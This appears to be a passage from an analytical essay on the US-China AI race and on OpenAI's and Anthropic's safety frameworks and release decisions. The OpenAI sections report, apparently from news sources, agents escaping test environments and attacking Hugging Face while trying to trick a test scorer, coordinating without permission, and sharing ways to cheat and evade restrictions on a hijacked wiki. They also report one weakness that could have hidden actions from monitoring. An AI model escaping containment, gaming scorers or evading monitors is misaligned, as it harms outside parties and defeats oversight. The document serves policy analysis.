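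Amodei accepts a limit to this argument too. In the same sentence as his warning about authoritarian states, he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would stop even if China continued.

Some officials who talk about a race do not accept the first premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Sacks said winning meant that the world would run on American technology. The government has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. These officials are describing a contest for customers, in which the loser can catch up later, so their statements support a race to superintelligence less than they seem to.

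### China's aims

China's published plans focus mostly on using AI widely. Transformer reports that the government's most comprehensive strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The initiative aims to spread AI through industry, partly to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits it to very little.

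The Chinese government has not gathered the country's computing power into a single project, as a state-led attempt to build AGI would probably require. Chinese AI companies also have much less money than American ones. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race, concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes him with approval.

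Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Chinese companies may spend less because American export controls limit the chips they can buy, not because they lack ambition, and a published plan would not mention a secret project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that nobody is in a race to AGI yet, since governments invest little in the most advanced systems, researchers still move between countries, and many developers let anyone download their models. The United States is not racing by those tests either, but American companies are trying to build superintelligence without a government project, and Chinese companies could do the same.

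Most of the people who make this case also work together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* with Matthew Rendall, and much of Transformer's article comes from a paper that its reporter wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. But China specialists outside this group agree with them about the government's priorities. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. The evidence suggests that the Chinese state has not made superintelligence a priority, but it does not rule out that the state will do so later or that someone else in China will build it.

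### The American lead

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Any figure for the gap would be uncertain, because AI companies do not show outsiders their best models and capability tests are imprecise. American analysts had a similar problem with the missile gap until satellites let them look for launchers.

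The size of the American lead over China determines how cautious the United States can be on its own. If it is a year ahead and safety work would take an extra six months, it can do the work and still be first, but if the work would take ten years, it needs an agreement with China. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and that the American lead was nowhere near that long.

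The fourth premise is therefore a weaker objection to short delays. Amodei has proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, which is shorter than even a fairly modest lead over China.

The lead may also be hard to keep, however fast American companies go. A competitor can train its own model on the answers of a better one, or steal the better one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security, on which only the highest level protects against the most determined attacks by a powerful state. In 2025 experts generally put AI companies at level two or three. If China can copy American models, faster progress in the United States also speeds China up, and a pause would leave China with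 less to copy. The White House's complaint about theft is therefore partly a reason to slow down, or at least to improve security first.

### The case against racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions that might justify a race also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, a state about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack first. They also warn that a race could lead to humans losing control of AI. It could undermine liberal democracy too, because a victorious American government, or a company working for it, could use superintelligence against American citizens. The third premise therefore depends on who would control the technology in the United States as well as in China.

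*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is more doubtful about war. It argues that it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, particularly while officials dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Either country might take the risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, makes a crisis more likely.

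The same paper argues that Aschenbrenner's plan to build up a lead and then use it for safety work succeeds only if China does not attack in the meantime and the American government wants to use its lead that way. The paper finds little sign that the Trump administration wants to. The project's leaders would also have to slow down just as victory seemed close, when slowing down would be hardest.

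Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show where they disagree with advocates of racing. Two countries each decide whether to race. The table shows how good each outcome is for one of the countries. The first values are those an advocate might choose, and three successive revisions follow. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

| Outcome for one country | Advocate of racing | Racing is more dangerous | Winning is less decisive | Cooperation is possible |
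|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the advocate's payoffs, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races too.

The first revision lowers the value of a race between the two. If racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more powerful one replaces it. Finding out that a model is dangerous also does little good if the developer would fall too far behind by holding it back. Some dangers require new laws or treaties, which take time to negotiate even if AI research speeds up.

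The second revision lowers the value of racing alone, because a country might need to be far ahead to dominate the others, and a rival could prevent such a lead by theft or sabotage. The third raises the value of both countries holding back, because they could then work together on safety.

With the final values, the best choice depends on how likely the rival is to hold back. If that probability is *p*, holding back is worth 5*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is greater than 1/3.

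Until the last revision, racing is never worse than holding back. Both give 3 if the rival holds back, and if the rival races, racing gives 1 and holding back gives 0. With these numbers, the dangers of racing are not enough to make restraint the better choice. The countries also have to gain something by cooperating, so the critics' case depends on the fifth premise.

There is an exception: if a race would probably end in human extinction, a country might do better to let its rival win than to race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but set it aside. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they think such certainty is unrealistic.

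### Pausing before negotiating

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show China that the Americans were serious, and the two countries would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

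Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. He supports coordinating with China on safety but also wants to keep the export controls that hold China back. His position assumes that the United States negotiates best when it is ahead.

Each plan has a weakness. If the Americans pause and China expects them to resume when talks fail, it could drag out the talks while it catches up. But if the Americans keep building while they negotiate, China may reasonably conclude that they want an agreement only once they have won. Lifland's plan would at least test the second premise, because China's response to a pause would be better evidence of its intentions than its published plans are. The United States would lose part of its lead, however, and the pause might have to be long before those intentions became clear.

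### Verification and secret cheating

Inspectors could probably monitor an agreement for some years, because training the most capable models still takes large clusters of computers, which are relatively easy to find. But an inspector who learns enough to confirm that a company is obeying the rules may also learn its secrets, so each side has a reason to keep inspectors out.

Monitoring will also get harder as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less hardware. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that they will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely accessible computers. An agreement might therefore only delay superintelligence. A delay could be enough for Lifland, who wants to hold off dangerous AI until researchers know how to build it safely, but only if they learn how before monitoring fails.

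Secret cheating on an agreement matters most if a small lead is decisive. If a few months' advantage would let one country dominate the world, a single hidden project could defeat the agreement, whereas the other side would have time to discover the project and respond if dominance required a lead of years. People who expect AI to improve explosively therefore have more reason to distrust agreements, but they also have more reason to fear a race, since people are more likely to lose control of AI that improves very fast.

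A country that detects cheating also needs a way to punish it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions but admit that few people have worked out detailed proposals. Other writers suggest that countries threaten to sabotage any project that goes too far. This might work for a while, but if the project's defences could stop sabotage, the only remaining threat would be to bomb its data centres.

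Rival countries can cooperate in some ways without inspecting each other. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want a Soviet officer to be able to start a war without orders. The United States and China have a similar reason to share AI safety methods, since neither wants the other to lose control of its AI.

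In May 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI. After their summit in Washington that September, China's foreign ministry said the two countries would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. But the White House gave no starting date, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would disclose. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents.

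The next round of talks was due by November. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

None of these announced terms limits how fast either country may build AI. McGuire thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support. The talks do little to refute the fifth premise, since enemies can keep a hotline open without trusting each other. The exchange on testing may be more useful, because inspectors could not enforce a limit on dangerous abilities unless both sides agreed on how to measure them.

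### How the belief hardens

Someone who is already convinced that China is racing can interpret almost anything it does as confirmation. They can take a plan to lead the world in AI as proof, and a later plan that leaves out superintelligence as a sign that China is hiding its aims. They can see support for international rules as a trick by a country that is behind. In 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists, the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, accused politicians like him of "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. Any of these interpretations could be correct, but a person who accepts all of them has made the belief impossible to refute.

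Preparing for a race can also provoke one. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policy came to focus on both helping domestic companies reach AGI and slowing China down, which led to sweeping export controls in October 2022. Phenomenal World (2025) judged that the chip restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as contained it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns of a "snowball effect", in which harsher American measures lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Americans could then see China's reaction as proof that they were right to act.

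Talk of a race may also weaken people in China who favour caution. The White House opened its July 2025 AI plan by saying the United States was in a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made things very hard for people arguing for safety measures in China. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because China might start racing in response. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue that a country that races may convince its rival that it has to race as well.

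The belief is also useful to the people who promote it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 comments on the White House plan, partly to argue for looser copyright rules. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race a critical asset for American AI companies because it brings them government patronage.

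Companies that share the goal of keeping America ahead of China recommend opposite policies. Nvidia, which sells chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies, wants tighter limits on chip exports to China. Each policy would help the business of the company recommending it. Motivated reasoning could explain this pattern, but so could ordinary lobbying or an honest disagreement shaped by each company's experience.

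None of this shows that the belief is false. Chinese companies are capable competitors, their government could decide to race at any time, and an authoritarian monopoly on superintelligence would be terrible no matter who profits from saying so. If China starts racing, the people who warned about it will seem to have been right, but it will be very hard to tell whether China raced because the United States did or would have done so anyway.

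## OpenAI's release decisions from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's leaders have named both Google and China as reasons to build AI quickly. Outsiders can more easily judge how much these fears affect the company's caution by looking at how it tests and releases its models. Since December 2023 it has had written rules for these decisions, so they can compare its conduct with its promises.

### Shorter safety tests

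In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush their tests of GPT-4o, which the company had launched that May. They had about a week to do the testing. One person told the paper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

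In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for testing that had once taken months, and its sources blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier model, said that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

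Automation can shorten a test without making it worse if the testers already know what they are looking for. It helps less with abilities that nobody thought to look for, which may include the ones that took two months to find in GPT-4. OpenAI also set the GPT-4o deadline itself. It announced the model the day before Google's annual developer conference and may have wanted to announce before Google did, but nothing forced it to.

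### The Preparedness Framework and its rival clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards are required for which dangerous abilities. Under the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in several areas, including cybersecurity. It would release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

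In April 2025 OpenAI replaced these ceilings in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which allows it to release a model with High abilities once safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. A model with Critical abilities also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders.

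The change was smaller than it looks, because the old ratings already took safeguards into account. A model with a dangerous ability could have been rated medium if its safeguards were good enough. But OpenAI would have had to defend that rating, whereas now it only has to judge that its safeguards are sufficient. When it made the change, it had not decided what safeguards Critical models would need; *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, noted that the responses to Critical thresholds were "not yet specified".

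According to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), the new version also said that OpenAI might change its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar protections. Fortune (2025) reported that this could extend to releasing a model with "critical risk", and that the changes split safety experts, some of whom commended OpenAI for publishing an update voluntarily. OpenAI said it would adjust its requirements only after confirming that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledging the adjustment, and judging that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

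The clause turns the replaceability argument into a company rule. The argument works fairly well for misuse, because if criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, denying them OpenAI's prevents less harm. It works badly for models that act against their makers' intentions, because each additional one can do its own damage, however many already exist. The promise to stay more careful than the rival is also of limited reassurance, because the least careful company would set the standard that OpenAI had to beat.

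### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. Some escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data.

OpenAI did not notice its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face for about a week. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

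METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, investigated at OpenAI's request and published their report on 26 August. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, though no person had told them to attack anyone. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

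One warning came in late May, when an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet, which they were not supposed to do. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team made repairs and the tests resumed. The leaders who handled the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating, much as the officials who launched Challenger did not know about the waived launch constraint.

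OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that they "should have". METR and Redwood could not settle the matter because OpenAI had asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, after these signals had appeared.

OpenAI already had tools that monitored its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It also left out many of the safeguards it applies to its products, because it wanted to see what the models could do. That is a sound reason to remove limits on a model's behaviour during a test, but removing them makes monitoring more important. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

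On the published evidence, this looks more like negligence than recklessness, as the *Model Penal Code* defines those terms. Some employees saw the agents misbehave, but nobody appears to have recognised that the agents might attack another company and let them continue anyway. But most of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself, and the Alabama attorney general has since subpoenaed the company.

Critics thought that OpenAI had also broken its own rules. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading of the framework, the models had already reached the Critical level. If so, the framework required safeguards during development that the models evidently lacked. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's specific questions about this. It might have replied that Hugging Face was not the kind of hardened target that the definition of Critical requires,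 or that hundreds of agents working together are not a fair measure of one model.

### The August pause

On 28 July Altman said that the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training. He added that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Ten days later OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the attack. It had reached this conclusion only the night before.

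OpenAI stopped internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security standards, but according to the Center for AI Safety, it still planned to release the model. On 18 August, OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run would stay on hold for longer. New monitoring would increase the computing power needed for parts of training by about 20% on average.

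These were real sacrifices, but OpenAI still planned to release Astra and continued smaller training runs. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work, "but neither is stopping".

OpenAI gave slightly different reasons at different times. Altman blamed the attack for the pause in training, but the company later told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). The two statements are compatible because they concern different measures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both the attack and the findings about Astra.

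That day OpenAI also said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The Financial Times had reported that the company disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks at the end of July and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

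### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it described Astra in *Path to Astra* (2026) as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

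The company therefore knew before the release that Astra was dangerous without safeguards. It argued that the safeguards reduced the risk enough, and published some of its test results:

- When testers tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July attack.
- When testers gave the models the hardest tasks from the July test in a simulated environment, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests. Astra never did.

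The refusal rate is a large improvement but would not stop a determined attacker on its own. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including extra restrictions on suspicious accounts and software that looks for misuse. The second result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed that test around an incident it already understood, and the next incident may be different, as the company acknowledged in August.

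The rollout began on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use its advanced cybersecurity abilities, and more people who defend computer systems would get access later. OpenAI had given up several weeks and, for a time, some customers in cybersecurity, but it still went ahead with the general release.

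Three days later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described AI leaders as asking governments and rivals for restraint because they felt unable to slow down safely on their own. Pachocki was writing about how fast companies should build later models, so his warning did not strictly contradict the release. But OpenAI had restarted its largest training run nine days before he published it.

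### The incident OpenAI did not disclose

On 4 September, the day after the rollout began, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki for programmers that spring. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* cites outside researchers who said they found more than 15,000 edits, in which agents shared ways to cheat on tasks and avoid OpenAI's restrictions.

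Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of this weeks earlier but kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four people said that investigators who wanted to look into such activity more widely had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged the investigation. It also said that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in the report on that attack.

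The next day OpenAI acknowledged the incident and said its disclosure practices "need to expand", according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The company said it had not disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", as Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reported.

This explanation is weak even if it is sincere. The similarity was worth reporting because one breakout might be a fluke, but a second suggests a pattern. The two cases may also have differed. In the Hugging Face case, agents that OpenAI had told to hack in a test also hacked outside it, whereas one expert told Reuters that the German case suggested such behaviour might not be confined to tests of hacking.

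The Next Web pointed out that when OpenAI launched Astra, it said the model still sometimes tried to evade human oversight, while withholding an actual case of its agents doing so. If Reuters' sources are right about the dates, customers and regulators had to judge the Astra release without information that OpenAI had. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

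### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September another research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days.

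During the short pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, though the company said it found no easy way out that its monitors would have missed. OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting training, which would otherwise have continued with them in place.

On 22 October two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, said that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

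On 28 September, while training was still on hold, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for staying within its limits and called it the company's most aligned model so far.

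### Safeguards or rewritten rules

On a favourable reading, OpenAI recognised a danger, told the public and spent weeks on safeguards before it released Astra. Nobody outside the company made it classify the model as Critical, and the classification brought stricter requirements. The decision on GPT-6.1 is stronger evidence for this reading, because a bad test result led the company to abandon a planned release.

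A less favourable reading is that OpenAI rewrote its rules to suit its next product. In 2025 it removed the fixed ceilings it had set in 2023, before it had a model it classified as High in cybersecurity. It left the safeguards for Critical models undecided, then announced that it was rewriting the framework when it already had such a model and wanted to sell it. Two weeks later it declared the safeguards sufficient. Compton and Oppenheimer, by contrast, agreed on their condition for stopping the atomic bomb project before they knew whether the bomb would meet it.

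OpenAI does not seem to have used the rival clause, which would have required a public admission. *Path to Astra* relies on the strength of the safeguards and does not mention what competitors had released. The old rules might not have stopped Astra either, since OpenAI could have argued that limits on access reduced the remaining risk to medium.

Both readings could be partly right, because safeguards can be good even if a company chose its standard to fit them. GPT-6.1 shows that a test can stop a release, but OpenAI was already selling its predecessor, so it probably gave up less by shelving GPT-6.1 than it would have by withholding the original Astra. The evidence would be more convincing if OpenAI had stopped a release as important as Astra's under a rule it had written in advance, with an outsider judging whether the model met it.

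### The call for common limits

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed such rules for the whole industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that OpenAI would give up on superintelligence if building it meant people lost control of their future. They called for limits on how much more capable AI may become than people. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were sufficient, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Altman said on X that this was "not a natural position" for him because he loved technological acceleration, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

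They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model gives the correct next words in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. The model would get the same score if it treated four words as equally likely at each step.

Perplexity is hard to compare between companies unless they use the same text and count its units the same way. It also measures general ability rather than danger, so two models with equal scores might differ greatly in how well they hack or whether they obey instructions. Altman and Brockman accept that companies would need other tests too. They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, an area where OpenAI's own systems had failed in July.

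The essay argues that shared standards are necessary so that careful companies do not fall behind. Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", though they gave no figure. They also wrote that they often made safety decisions without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. In the Armstrong model, a binding minimum level of safety would prevent any team from gaining an advantage by undercutting the others on safety.

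OpenAI has also published its perplexity scores over time so that others can compare their progress. Without a binding limit, publishing the scores could make matters worse, because in the same model, teams often take greater risks once they can see how close their rivals are. Publishing them would be more useful as part of an agreement, since companies are more willing to stop if they can quickly see that others have stopped.

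Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to a company that did not. Until someone settles these points, OpenAI commits itself to little by supporting the idea. The proposal also sets no condition under which OpenAI would stop if its rivals refused to join.

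Meanwhile, OpenAI has continued to release products based on Astra. On 29 September, two days before it resumed training, it added an appendix to Astra's safety documentation (OpenAI, 2026) about "dots", which it described as "always-on agents built to handle everything".

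## Anthropic's pledge to pause, from 2023 to the delay of November 2026

On 19 September 2023, three years before Altman and Brockman's essay, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements for them, even if its rivals carried on. It used "scaling" to mean making models more capable, whether with more computing power or better algorithms.

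### The promise of 2023

Anthropic sorted AI models into safety levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its own models at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a real risk of catastrophe, defined as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk that someone could cause a catastrophe on purpose, or would show early signs of being able to survive and copy itself without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic would need security strong enough to keep criminals from stealing it and to make theft expensive even for a government. Before releasing it, the company would need experts to search thoroughly for a risk of catastrophe and find none.

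The promise did not depend on what anyone else did. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals took the opposite position. Anthropic told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it was adopting its policy "unilaterally", and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable part. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards.

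Anthropic's safety staff applied the policy in February 2025, when they warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, he delayed the release for more tests and later called the decision painful. After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Safety staff could evidently delay a valuable product, but because the test results were favourable, Anthropic did not have to choose between its promise and a long delay.

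### What version 3.0 put in its place

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do. The most demanding standards are in the second group, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The difference matters most for AI that could do the work of a large team of top researchers, or dramatically speed up that work. Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that no user, thief or employee could use it to cause a catastrophe, and that it is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic itself promised ambitious research on security, records of all its critical AI development and systematic checks on how its models behave. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk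 but does not guarantee how safe AI this advanced will be.

Anthropic also promised to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and whether the benefits justify those risks. It publishes a list of safety goals too, and describes them as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic still promises in an appendix to delay, but the promise now depends on competitors. The forum post *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* quotes the appendix as saying that a company with a lead must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it has used up the lead. Anthropic also promised to follow the industry-wide standards when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. That February, Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

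| Anthropic has a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, and... | 2023 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| it has a significant lead | Pause | Delay until it has contained the risk or lost the lead |
| its rivals are clearly meeting the industry-wide standards | Pause | Meet the same standards |
| it has no clear lead and its rivals are careless | Pause | No promise to pause |

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have dropped out of the race whenever it could not make a dangerous model safe. In version 3.0, the level of care Anthropic promises depends on how far ahead it thinks it is. Similarly, when the teams in the Armstrong model know each other's positions, the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead narrows.

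### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic called this a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused and the others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

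A second reason, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher risk level, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. The company openly acknowledged that its own rules might encourage motivated reasoning in this way.

But the new policy creates a similar incentive. Anthropic now has to judge whether it has a significant lead and whether its rivals are careful, and it can avoid a delay by deciding that the race is close. The participants in the lawsuit experiment favoured their own side even after reading a complete file of evidence, and Anthropic has much less evidence about a competitor's unreleased models. An outside assessor would have reduced the problem under either policy.

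Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to change the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself to pause even if no other developer did, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A commenter on the post quoted an earlier description of such commitments, under which a developer would delay its work "if needed", and thought it would be strange to read this as excusing a developer whose rivals did not delay.

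Transformer titled its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. A promise to stop regardless of competitors is most valuable when competitors are close behind, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before the situation it feared had occurred. However, it announced the change openly. If its leaders no longer intended to keep the promise, leaving it in place would have misled anyone who relied on it.

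### From the September essay to the stock market

Seven months later Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he published on 12 September 2026, he warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Amodei later summarised his plan as three steps:

1. AI companies should let independent evaluators work inside them, with access much like an employee's.
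2. Democratic governments and the industry should work together to govern the pace of AI.
3. The United States should seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for anyone else. It was also the least demanding, since evaluators can watch a company without slowing it down.

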